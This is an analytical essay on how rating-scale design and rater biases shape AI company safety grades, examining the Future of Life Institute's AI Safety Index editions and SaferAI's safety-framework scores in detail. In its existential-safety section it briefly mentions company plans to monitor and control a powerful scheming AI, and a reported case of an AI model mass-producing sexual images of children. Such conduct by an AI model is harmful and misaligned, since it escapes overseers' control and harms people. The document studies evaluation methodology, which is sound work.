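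Designers have long known that they can spread the scores by moving the levels. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, advises that on a scale with five phrases, the second and fourth should be closer in meaning to the middle phrase than to the extremes. People slightly above or below average then get a different rating from average people. This puts the cut-offs where most of the cases are, as a well-placed indicator does.

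When a rater moves levels closer together to separate weak companies, equal steps in the score no longer stand for equal steps in performance. *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales* (2020) found consistently weaker correlations in several studies when the anchors were unevenly spaced. The rater should therefore be careful about averaging the results or comparing the sizes of gaps.

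The numbers printed next to a scale's labels can change the ratings people give. *Rating scales: numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels* (1991) reports an experiment in which people rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale with the same words at each end. The average was 6.4 when the points ran from 0 to 10, and the equivalent of 7.3 when they ran from −5 to +5. People apparently read 0 as a lack of success and −5 as outright failure, so they avoided the lower half of the second scale.

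### Leniency, severity, central tendency and halo

Leniency appears on almost any rating form. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), thirty graduate students rated three professors and were lenient on all three formats, including a Smith-Kendall scale. The consequences of a rating seem to affect leniency more than the form does. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 studies in 1997 and found that ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were nearly a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or staff development. Unlike supervisors, independent safety reviewers mostly do not have to keep working with the people they rate.

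Severity is the opposite bias, and reviewers of AI companies may have more reason for it. In 1982 Teresa Amabile and Ann Glazebrook asked people to evaluate material their peers had written. People who believed their audience outranked them were harsher, as were those who felt intellectually insecure within their group. A reviewer whose name appears on a public report might worry more about seeming naive than seeming strict. If all the reviewers are equally strict, the gaps between companies remain until scores bunch at the bottom of the scale.

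People's judgments shift towards the middle of the cases they have seen, an effect called central tendency. In 1910 Harry Hollingworth asked people to reproduce hand movements of various lengths. They made the short movements too long and the long ones too short, and the length they got right depended on which other lengths were in the series. Central tendency compresses scores by raising those of the weakest cases and lowering those of the strongest.

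Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated the halo effect in 1977 by showing each of 118 students one of two interviews with the same teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating, although his looks and accent were the same in both.

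Halo hides differences between a company's domain scores but spreads out the overall scores of different companies. In the field study by Hoffman and colleagues, the average correlation between dimensions was 0.58 on the standard form and 0.40 on the form with examples. If the six domains of a safety rating had an average correlation of 0.58, averaging them would keep 81% of the spread between companies, compared with 71% at 0.40. A rubric that helps reviewers judge each domain separately could therefore make domain scores more accurate but overall scores more bunched. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers don't seem to show severe halo, at least for some companies, since xAI's domain scores in December 2025 were far apart.

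### Why fixed standards drift towards comparison

Allen Parducci, a psychologist, developed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to explain how the other cases a person sees affect each judgement. The theory combines two tendencies. People place a case according to how far it lies between the lowest and highest cases in the set, and they also try to use each part of the scale about equally often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted judgement is

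J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the case's position in the range, so a case halfway between the lowest and highest has an R of 0.5. F is the share of the other cases that rank below it. The weight w is often close to 0.5.

Suppose a reviewer sees four companies whose true levels of practice are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another reviewer sees the same four plus an outstanding company at level 10. With w at 0.5, the theory predicts these judgements:

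| True level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement with four companies | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | – |
| Judgement with five companies | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1 |

Including the outstanding company cuts the gaps between the other four companies' ratings almost in half, although their practices have not changed. If people judged only by range, the gaps would shrink further, to 0.11, but people also tend to spread cases across the scale, which partly offsets the compression.

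Telling people to use their own fixed standards doesn't remove the effect. Parducci asked students to judge how wrong various acts were, by their own values. Some read a list of mostly minor misdeeds and others a list of mostly serious ones, with a few acts on both lists. Those who read the minor list judged the shared acts more harshly. Written anchors probably give reviewers a firmer standard than a general sense of right and wrong, but reviewers still have to decide whether a document meets the description, and the other documents they read can influence that decision.

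The theory also predicts that adding a very weak company should raise the other companies' scores. Mistral joined the AI Safety Index in July 2026 and came last. Yet four of the five companies whose scores had been close together in December scored lower in July, so if adding Mistral raised their scores, other changes between the two editions lowered them by more.

### The number of points on a scale

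Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman ran the best-known experiment on how the number of points on a scale affects ratings in 2000. They asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. The scales with two, three and four points did worst on several measures of reliability, validity and ability to separate cases. Scales with more points did better, up to about seven. With more than ten points, people were less consistent when they repeated the ratings.

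The National Research Council put the useful limit lower, reporting little gain beyond five categories and reduced reliability with fewer than three or more than nine. The two findings are close enough to support a rule of thumb that five to nine points are enough for a single judgement.

The AI Safety Index has thirteen letter grades, counting pluses and minuses, so a shortage of grades overall can't explain why its scores bunch. But only four of those grades are below a C−, and all five of the bunched companies had overall scores in that range in December 2025. Adding grades between B and A would not separate them. The finding on two-point scales doesn't carry over to total scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because although each yes-or-no item is crude, the sum of the items can take many values.

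### Training reviewers to share a standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a common idea of what each level means. In the version Hoffman and colleagues used, a trainer explains the dimensions and discusses behaviour typical of different levels. The raters then score a practice case and compare their scores as a group, and the trainer explains what the right score was and why.

The evidence for frame-of-reference training is stronger than for any scale format. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined studies of four kinds of rater training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The improvement was among the largest on a measure of how well raters recognise a person's particular strengths and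 weaknesses, which is useful for domain scores.

Results with experienced raters are less encouraging. In *The Effects of Rating Format and Rater Training on Performance Rating Accuracy*, Heneman (1984) tested 87 supervisors and did not find the gains he had predicted from either format or training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Both experiments were small enough to miss a modest benefit. Still, surgeons may have firm views about good suturing that a short session won't change, and experts in AI safety probably have equally firm views about good safety policy.

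Training also requires a correct answer to teach. A trainer can show a recorded meeting and give the score that experienced assessors agreed on. There is no comparable consensus on what grade a safety framework without numerical risk limits deserves, so the trainer would be teaching the rating organisation's own opinion. That might make the grades more consistent, but it would reduce some of the independence for which the organisation recruited outside experts.

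### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that every rater scores along with the real ones. Because the case is the same for everyone, differences in its scores show how differently people use the scale. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with surveys about how much say people felt they had in government. People in China rated their own influence higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a long-ruling party and Chinese voters had no such power. Respondents also rated several invented people with more or less influence. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

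The same correction could help when a panel changes between editions of a safety rating. Suppose one reviewer grades a company in December, a different reviewer grades it in July, and both also grade two invented companies. Company P has a safety framework with no risk thresholds, and company Q has one with clear thresholds and outside review.

| | December reviewer | July reviewer |
|---|---|---|
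| Grade for invented company P | D (1) | C (2) |
| Grade for invented company Q | B (3) | A (4) |
| Grade for the real company | C (2) | C (2) |
| Position of the real company | between P and Q | level with P |

King and colleagues' simplest method replaces the grade with a position: 1 for below P, 2 for level with P, 3 for between P and Q, 4 for level with Q, and 5 for above Q. The real company falls from 3 to 2, so its grade stayed at C only because the July reviewer is more generous.

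Vignettes can correct for differences between reviewers only if the reviewers understand them in the same way and each applies the same standard to invented and real companies. The second assumption is doubtful here, because a reviewer who distrusts a real company may discount its published promises but has no reason to distrust an invented one. Vignettes also can't separate companies that a reviewer has graded equally, so if one reviewer gives five companies a D, all five get the same corrected position. The method can reduce bunching only by combining several reviewers whose cut-offs differ.

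### Language models as graders

Researchers now often use language models to grade essays, summaries and other models' answers. A researcher can easily test a rubric this way by changing one sentence and repeating thousands of gradings. The results may not apply to people, but the models show some of the same biases.

AI models used as graders compress scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several models with human raters on 1,548 scores for traits of student essays, such as grammar and cohesion. When the human score rose by one point, the models' scores rose by 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. A grader with no more random error than a single human rater would have shown a rise of more than 0.50. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found compression on subjective rubrics. On a more objective rubric for task quality, agreement between models and people was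 88% of the agreement among people.

More detailed anchors sometimes increase agreement between raters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two older models a rubric with extra context and examples of high-, medium- and low-scoring essays, and had them grade each criterion separately. They measured agreement with human graders by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement on the quality of ideas rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Llama 3.1's stayed at 0.55, and its agreement on word choice fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

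Clearer wording can also make graders agree with each other without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five recent models grade news summaries and identified the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most. After another model rewrote those clauses, agreement among the five graders rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect. But the graders' scores came no closer to those of human experts, and on medical conversations and chat replies, the rewriting did not reliably improve agreement among the graders or with the experts. Reviewers on a safety panel could likewise start to agree after a rubric revision without becoming more accurate, and this would be harder to notice because there are no agreed right answers.

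How closely a model's ratings match human ratings also depends on which people are rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, but they seem to have valued different things than the experts did. Two careful panels of AI experts could likewise give different grades using the same rubric.

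*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested a more controlled procedure on four sets of texts. The researchers fixed the rubric's wording in advance, required the model to cite evidence for each score, and adjusted the scores to match the distribution of human scores. Performance fell when they removed any one of these steps. Safety raters could copy the first two, and SaferAI already publishes supporting quotes. The third requires trustworthy human scores, and the spread of human scores for AI developers is in dispute.

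### From workplace ratings to company grades

The influence of the other cases being rated probably carries over best to a panel of seven or eight experts. The experts who grade a domain all see the same small group of companies, a few of which are clearly ahead. Any resulting distortion would shift their grades in the same direction, so averaging the grades would not remove it, and close agreement between the experts would not be evidence against it.

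Biases that depend on memory should matter less for reviewers of AI companies, who can reread a safety framework with the rubric beside it, whereas the students in these experiments watched a recording and then rated it. An unrepresentative anchor could still mislead reviewers by directing their attention to the wrong passage. Reviewers also know these companies from years of news coverage and professional contact, so impressions from outside the evidence file may create a halo effect.

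The sizes of these effects do not transfer directly to a rating panel, and a panel could not check them on its own. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, adding examples reduced the average error in overall level from 0.71 to 0.63 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that small, an organisation would need about 150 graders in each of two groups, as well as correct scores for comparison. If it instead added examples to its rubric and the grades spread out in the next edition, it could not tell whether the examples had helped or the companies had changed.

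Companies can also change what they publish to suit a rubric. The students in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment rated the same recorded meetings whichever form they used, but an AI developer can read an anchor such as "clear thresholds with outside review" and put that phrase in its next framework. Specific examples are easier to copy than vague levels, so they could help reviewers in the first edition and become less useful once companies have learned the wording.

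## The AI Safety Index and its letter grades

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. Seven experts graded six companies for the first edition, in late 2024. The July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions use nearly the same procedure and most of the same indicators, so readers can follow the companies over a year and see how much of the bunching of grades comes from the grading itself.

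### From evidence sheets to a letter

Institute staff gather evidence from company publications, news reports and safety benchmarks, and arrange it in grading sheets for each of the six domains. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition, the reason it matters and the facts for every company side by side. One indicator in July 2025 was whether companies run human uplift trials, experiments that measure whether a model makes people better at causing harm. The sheet described one trial by Anthropic and listed "None" for the other six companies. Staff also send the companies a survey of about 35 questions on subjects they seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblowing policies, and add the answers to the sheets.

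Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per domain and can add comments. In November 2025, they had ten days to do this. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another mainly on how it has treated whistleblowers.

To average the grades, the institute converts the letters to numbers: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's domain scores in December 2025 were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67.

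A plain average of domains still gives some indicators much more weight than others. In July 2026, information sharing had ten indicators and governance had four. If a reviewer weights the indicators in a domain equally, each governance indicator counts for 4.2% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator for 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing makes up 12.5% of the total. The indicator for dangerous-capability tests, one of six in risk assessment, makes up 2.8%. Reviewers can adjust the weights within a domain but not between domains.

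### The scale that reviewers saw

In every edition since July 2025 the institute has said that reviewers get grading scales based on absolute performance standards and not on rankings. In Appendix A of the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed those scales at the end of its grading sheets. Three of them, in paraphrase, are:

| Grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
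|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high confidence of catching dangerous capabilities in time | All but guarantees that no catastrophe happens | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI |
| B | High confidence | High confidence of preventing catastrophe | Strategy very likely to prevent it |
| C | Moderate confidence, with worrying gaps | Moderate confidence | Strategy likely to prevent it |
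| D | Low confidence | Low confidence | Strategy may prevent it |
| F | No credible basis for catching them | Very low confidence, or no framework | Strategy unlikely to prevent it, or adds to the risk |

These anchors are absolute, since none of them mentions other companies. But they describe how confident a reviewer should be in an outcome rather than what a company has to do. A reviewer must judge how likely a document is to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and the scale doesn't specify whether an outside audit, for example, merits a C or a B. It also defines only five letters, while reviewers use thirteen grades, so each reviewer decides alone what separates a C from a C+.

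The top of the scale is far above current practice. An A in existential safety requires quantitative guarantees, but in July 2025 the institute found no company that had even estimated its own strategy's chance of success. Reviewers therefore have to grade companies in that domain almost entirely between F and D+.

The panel's comments fit the scale better in some domains than in others. On safety frameworks, the July 2025 reviewers concluded that no company could be trusted to prevent catastrophic risks with a high degree of confidence. The scale defines a B by that level of confidence, so the best score, a C at 2.15, is consistent with the comment. On risk assessment, the institute quoted a reviewer who had placed Anthropic first but had "very low confidence" that dangerous capabilities were being detected in time. Low confidence is a D on the printed scale, yet Anthropic averaged 2.5,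 a C+. The other reviewers may have been much more confident, or the panel may have given Anthropic some credit for being ahead of the other companies, which an absolute scale is supposed to rule out.

Later editions also give reviewers background on the EU's code of practice for AI and, since July 2026, on several US state laws. The institute tells reviewers not to treat this material as an official rubric.

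### Three editions compared

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
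| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Number of indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Number of reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Companies that answered the survey* | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Anthropic's overall score has stayed within 0.03 points, but its domain scores have changed much more. Between July and December 2025, it fell from 3.70 to 2.82 in governance but rose from 2.50 to 3.18 in risk assessment and from 2.15 to 2.65 in safety frameworks. By July 2026, it had dropped from a B to a C+ in risk assessment and risen from a B- to a B in governance. The overall score stayed flat mostly because gains in some domains happened to offset losses in others. This isn't a ceiling effect, because the scale goes up to 4.3 and no company's overall score has come near that.

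The lower group has been much less stable. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek appear in all three editions. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four was 0.86 points in July 2025, 0.15 in December and 0.85 in July 2026, all on the same scale.

### Why the lower group closed up and spread out again

Almost all of the narrowing came from DeepSeek, which gained 0.65 points between July and December 2025, and Z.ai, which gained 0.50. The scores of xAI and Meta barely changed. Reviewers had some reasons to raise Z.ai's score. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company had shared more about its risk assessments and was the only one that let outside testers publish their results without censorship.

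DeepSeek's gain is harder to explain. Its flagship model was R1 in both editions, and the company ignored the survey both times. But its score rose from 0 to 1.74 for information sharing and from 0 to 1.00 for risk assessment. The institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risks and that the company had helped to set standards. But the institute was still urging DeepSeek to publish basic model evaluations, and a company without those would seem to have earned another F for risk assessment on the July 2025 scale.

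This may be partly because the institute had changed what reviewers read. In July 2025 it conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which face more regulation at home and publish fewer voluntary policies. The December sheets therefore explained the Chinese rules in each domain, and reviewers gave credit for legal duties such as reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content. This was probably fairer, but it also raised the scores of all the Chinese companies, since the same rules apply to all of them, and so moved them closer to one another and to the American companies just above them.

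This cannot be the only reason, because the July 2026 sheets kept the explanation of Chinese law and DeepSeek still fell back to 0.47. New indicators don't explain the fall well either. The institute added two in July 2026, on safety incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. But DeepSeek also dropped from a D to an F in risk assessment and governance, and from a C- to a D- in information sharing, although the lists of indicators in those domains had not changed.

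Changes to the panel are another possible explanation. Four people have served on all three panels: the academics David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the youth advocacy group Encode. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in December 2025. After that edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined.

A rough calculation suggests that panel turnover alone could not have produced DeepSeek's rise and fall, and that at least some reviewers changed their judgment of the company between editions. Suppose every reviewer graded every domain and never changed their mind about DeepSeek. The two reviewers who joined would have had to give it an average of about 2.97, nearly a B, to raise its score from 0.37 with six reviewers to 1.02 with eight. Both were still on the panel of seven in July 2026, and their grades would have kept the average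 at 0.85 or above even if everyone else had given an F. The actual average was 0.47. Reviewers grade only some domains, so the calculation is not exact, but the gap is large.

The governance grades suggest that the panel has changed, from edition to edition, how it grades companies with almost no evidence to review. There is less evidence on DeepSeek than on most companies, and neither it nor Z.ai has ever published a whistleblowing policy. Both scored 1.35 for governance in July 2025. In December DeepSeek scored 1.14 and Z.ai 1.08, and in July 2026 both got an F, meaning a score below 0.7. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers disagreed about such companies in the latest edition. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers.

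Meta and xAI are different, because the evidence about them did change. Meta published a fuller safety framework, answered the survey and improved in four of the six domains. If the panel had only become stricter, Meta's grade would have fallen with the rest. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The wider spread of grades in July 2026 therefore partly reflects real differences between companies. December's grades were bunched together in good part because reviewers were generous to companies they knew little about.

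Moving an indicator from one domain to another can make a company's practices appear to have changed. In July 2025, lobbying on AI safety laws counted towards governance, and reviewers marked Google DeepMind down for it. By December, the institute had moved policy engagement, including lobbying, to information sharing. Google DeepMind's governance score rose by 0.80 and its information-sharing score fell by 0.72. The move explains only part of these changes, because the company had also told the institute more about its whistleblowing policy. The move also made lobbying count for less in the overall score. With equal weights, one of five indicators in a domain makes up 3.3% of the overall score, and one of ten makes up 1.7%.

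### Where the letter boundaries fall

The institute calls the numerical values of the letters "grade boundaries", and a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. Scores are in effect rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 falls just short of the 2.7 for a B-, so it is a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would have changed the July 2026 results considerably:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
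|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine companies would have received a better letter grade, and only Mistral would have failed. The institute could not have written that no company scored above a C+, or that one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed.

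Rounding down is defensible because requiring a company to reach a grade in full is a clear standard. But it means that one reviewer who grades slightly lower than the rest can lower a company's letter grade, while one who grades slightly higher can't raise it. If five reviewers give a company a B- and a sixth gives a C+, the average is 2.63 and the company gets a C+. If the sixth gives a B instead, the average is 2.75 and the company still gets a B-.

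The rule also makes F by far the widest grade. Most letters cover 0.3 or 0.4 points, but an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7. In July 2026, xAI scored 0.32 points higher than Mistral and both got an F, while Z.ai scored 0.23 points higher than xAI and got a better grade.

The institute uses arrows to mark changes of letter, so the arrows have these problems too. OpenAI's score fell 0.03 points between December 2025 and July 2026, from 2.31 to 2.28, and the company got a downward arrow because this took it below the boundary for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell 0.07 points and Alibaba Cloud's fell 0.11, but neither company got an arrow.

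The institute has not always applied its grade boundaries consistently. In July 2026 it gave OpenAI's 2.28 a C in the results table and a C+ in the sentence above it. Rounding to the nearest grade would make 2.28 a C+, but it would also make Anthropic's 2.66 a B-, and the institute gave that score a C+ in the same sentence. In July 2025 it gave DeepSeek a D for current harms in the summary table and a D- in the detailed table, where the score was 0.85. The web page for the latest edition lists values only for whole letters, not for pluses or minuses. None of this affects the numerical scores, which are therefore a better basis for comparing companies.

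### Existential safety as a floor

More companies fail existential safety than any other domain. The domain's four indicators cover a company's strategy for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.00 (D) | 1.22 (D) | D+ |
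| OpenAI | 0.67 (F) | 1.00 (D) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 (D-) | 1.15 (D) | D |
| Meta | 0.33 (F) | 0.33 (F) | F |
| xAI | 0.23 (F) | 0.40 (F) | F |
| Z.ai | 0.00 (F) | 0.33 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 (F) | 0.00 (F) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.00 (F) | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

Five of seven companies got an F in July 2025, five of eight in December and six of nine in July 2026.

The panel argues for these grades on the grounds that companies say they are building systems that could surpass people, some within a few years, yet none has a credible plan for keeping control. One reviewer wrote in July 2025 that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan", and another in December called racing ahead without one a "foundational hypocrisy". If the grades measure whether a company could control a superintelligent system, companies with no plan all fail equally, and ranking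 them would suggest progress towards a goal that none of them is near.

The companies that failed differed in their safety work. In its July 2025 sheets, the institute counted 12 research papers relevant to extreme risks from OpenAI, 6 from Meta, and none from xAI, Zhipu AI or DeepSeek. All five got an F. OpenAI had also put $10 million into grants for outside researchers. Reviewers marked it down because it had lost much of its safety staff and had failed to meet commitments on aligning superintelligent AI, which may be good reasons for a low grade. But OpenAI got the same grade as DeepSeek, for which the institute had found no safety research, no strategy and no plan for monitoring its models.

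The reviewers' comments in December distinguished between companies that had received the same letter grade. They noted that Z.ai had disclosed a relatively concrete monitoring and control mechanism, though it was not adequate for a powerful scheming AI, and was working on a plan for existential risk. xAI and Meta had made no commitments on monitoring and control, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public strategy. In July 2026 the panel gave Meta some credit for starting to engage with the subject but still graded it F.

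The wording of the scale contributes to this. It covers only how likely a company's strategy is to prevent catastrophe, so a reviewer who follows it closely has no reason to reward research or grants, although these make up half of the domain's indicators. The reviewers seem to have rewarded them anyway, but mostly for the leaders. In July 2026 they found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had "no explicit safety strategy", and that the three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. If the reviewers had applied the scale literally, these three would have received an F, as six companies below them did.

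Some of the individual grades can be inferred from the December averages. If the same reviewers graded all eight companies in this domain, six is the only number of reviewers, up to eight, that could have produced the published scores. In that case, all six gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud an F, Z.ai and Meta each received at least four Fs, and xAI received at least three. The numerical scores still differ somewhat because one or two reviewers gave a D or so, but a single reviewer can account for a gap like the one between xAI's 0.40 and Meta's 0.33.

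The Fs are a reasonable judgment of whether these companies are ready for superintelligent AI, but they describe each company's practices poorly. The institute wants the index to reward improvement, yet a company that makes useful progress by drafting its first plan may still get the same published grade.

In December, the overall scores of the five lower-scoring companies were within 0.19 points of each other. Without the existential safety domain, they would have been within 0.16 points, so the floor in that domain did not cause the bunching.

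Floor effects have since appeared in other domains. The eight companies in the December edition received 8 Fs among their 48 domain grades. In July 2026 the same eight received 13, including several in risk assessment and governance, and Mistral received another five. The institute also now prints only letters for the domains in its main results, so readers can no longer see whether an F stands for 0.0 or 0.6. They can sometimes estimate the average behind a company's Fs from its overall score. Mistral's sixth grade was a D-, and its overall score of 0.33 implies that its five failing domains averaged between 0.19 and 0.26, so at least one reviewer must have given it better than an F in at least one of them.

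### Silence and the survey

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. It also notes that letting experts weigh indicators as they see fit can make the grades less consistent.

A company that ignores the survey loses points in two ways. Answering it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, worth at most 0.07 points overall with equal weights. The missing evidence lowers the company's score more. In December 2025 xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but its survey answers described who oversees whistleblowing, how investigations stay independent and how it protects staff from retaliation. It scored 1.20 for governance, a D. It did not answer in 2026 and got an F. Meta, which had not responded to either survey in 2025, answered in 2026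 and rose from a D to a D+ in governance and from a D- to a D+ in information sharing. Both companies changed in other ways too, so their survey responses don't fully explain the changes in their grades.

Companies with extensive public documents can score well without answering the index's survey. Anthropic did not answer in July 2025 and still came first, with 3.70 for information sharing. Answering doesn't guarantee a good score. In July 2026, Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, but they finished 0.01 points apart.

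Disclosing nothing lowers a company's grade for the policies it has in place, but it can also protect the company from a bad grade for its past conduct. For the July 2025 index, the institute compared whistleblowing policies with a long checklist, marking each item out of 10. OpenAI averaged 3.56, the best of the seven companies, and Google DeepMind averaged 1.54. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which had disclosed nothing, averaged zero. Yet each scored 1.35 for governance as a whole, ahead of Google DeepMind at 1.00 and Meta at 0.85. Reviewers had marked Google DeepMind and Meta down for publicly documented lobbying against safety laws and past retaliation against employees. The sheets listed no whistleblowing cases for the two Chinese companies.

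### What the confidential grades conceal

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, perhaps so that reviewers can judge powerful companies frankly. It publishes many of their comments without names, so readers can't match a comment to a grade. They can't tell, for example, whether the reviewer with very low confidence in Anthropic's testing gave it a D or a B. They also can't tell whether DeepSeek's 1.14 for governance in December came from reviewers who all gave it about a D, or from some who failed it for disclosing nothing and others who gave it a C because nobody had complained.

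The same secrecy leaves the cause of the December cluster partly unclear. Four reviewers graded companies in all three editions, and their grades would show whether the same people scored the lower companies closer together and then further apart again. The institute could publish the four reviewers' average grades without revealing any individual's grades.

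## SaferAI's percentage scores for safety frameworks

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI publishes every score that goes into its totals, so readers can check which parts of the rubric narrow the gaps between companies' scores.

### How the totals are built

Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. They used 65 criteria, grouped into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds possible dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it is near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

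Weights within a dimension vary a lot. Covering the main risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the total, while promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings counts for less than 0.2%. Each criterion has a checklist. The one for finding unknown risks requires a dedicated search before a model's release and details of the searchers' time, access and expertise. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a much coarser rubric than SaferAI's, with seven criteria graded from A to F.

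Graders choose one of seven levels for each criterion:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | "Barely acknowledged" |
| 25% | "Partially addressed with limited information" |
| 50% | "Moderately addressed with decent information" |
| 75% | "Well addressed with substantial detail" |
| 90% | "Addressed excellently with comprehensive detail" |
| 100% | "Highest possible standard" |

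The levels are closer together at the ends than in the middle. Stelling and colleagues explain that distinguishing a missing commitment from a minimal one takes more precision than distinguishing two middling ones. The closer spacing makes sense at the bottom, where many of the scores are, but achieves very little at the top. Of the 780 scores in their detailed table, fifteen are 90% and only one is 100%, which Anthropic got for specifying how often it will test its models. The better frameworks mostly get 25%, 50% or 75%, where the steps are widest.

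### Whether graders can tell "partially" from "moderately"

The anchor for 25% is that details are "sparse and underdeveloped", and the anchor for 50% is that "important gaps remain". Both can fit the same case, because a framework with sparse details has important gaps. The checklists help graders know what to look for, but graders still have to decide how many missing items make a 25% rather than a 50%.

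One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed everything for consistency, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This careful process doesn't produce the two independent sets of scores needed to calculate how often graders choose different levels.

The paper does contain an accidental test. Its discussion of the results and its detailed table sometimes give different scores for the same company on the same criterion:

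| Criterion | Company | Discussion | Detailed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | OpenAI | 50% | 25% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | Meta | 50% | 75% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | Anthropic | 50% | 75% |
| Internal audit | G42 | 10% in one place, 25% in another | 50% |

The detailed table probably preserves an earlier round of scoring, since some of its totals also differ slightly from those in the main results (Anthropic has 35% rather than 34%). Stelling and colleagues say that some companies revised their frameworks during the project, but these three American companies and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, are not among them. So unless the differences are typing errors, the team rated the same text at different levels on different occasions.

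The halting criterion is worth 3.25% of the total score. Moving OpenAI from "partially" to "moderately" on it would add 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point overall, so one or two such judgements could decide which company comes first.

### The twelve scores

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
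| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
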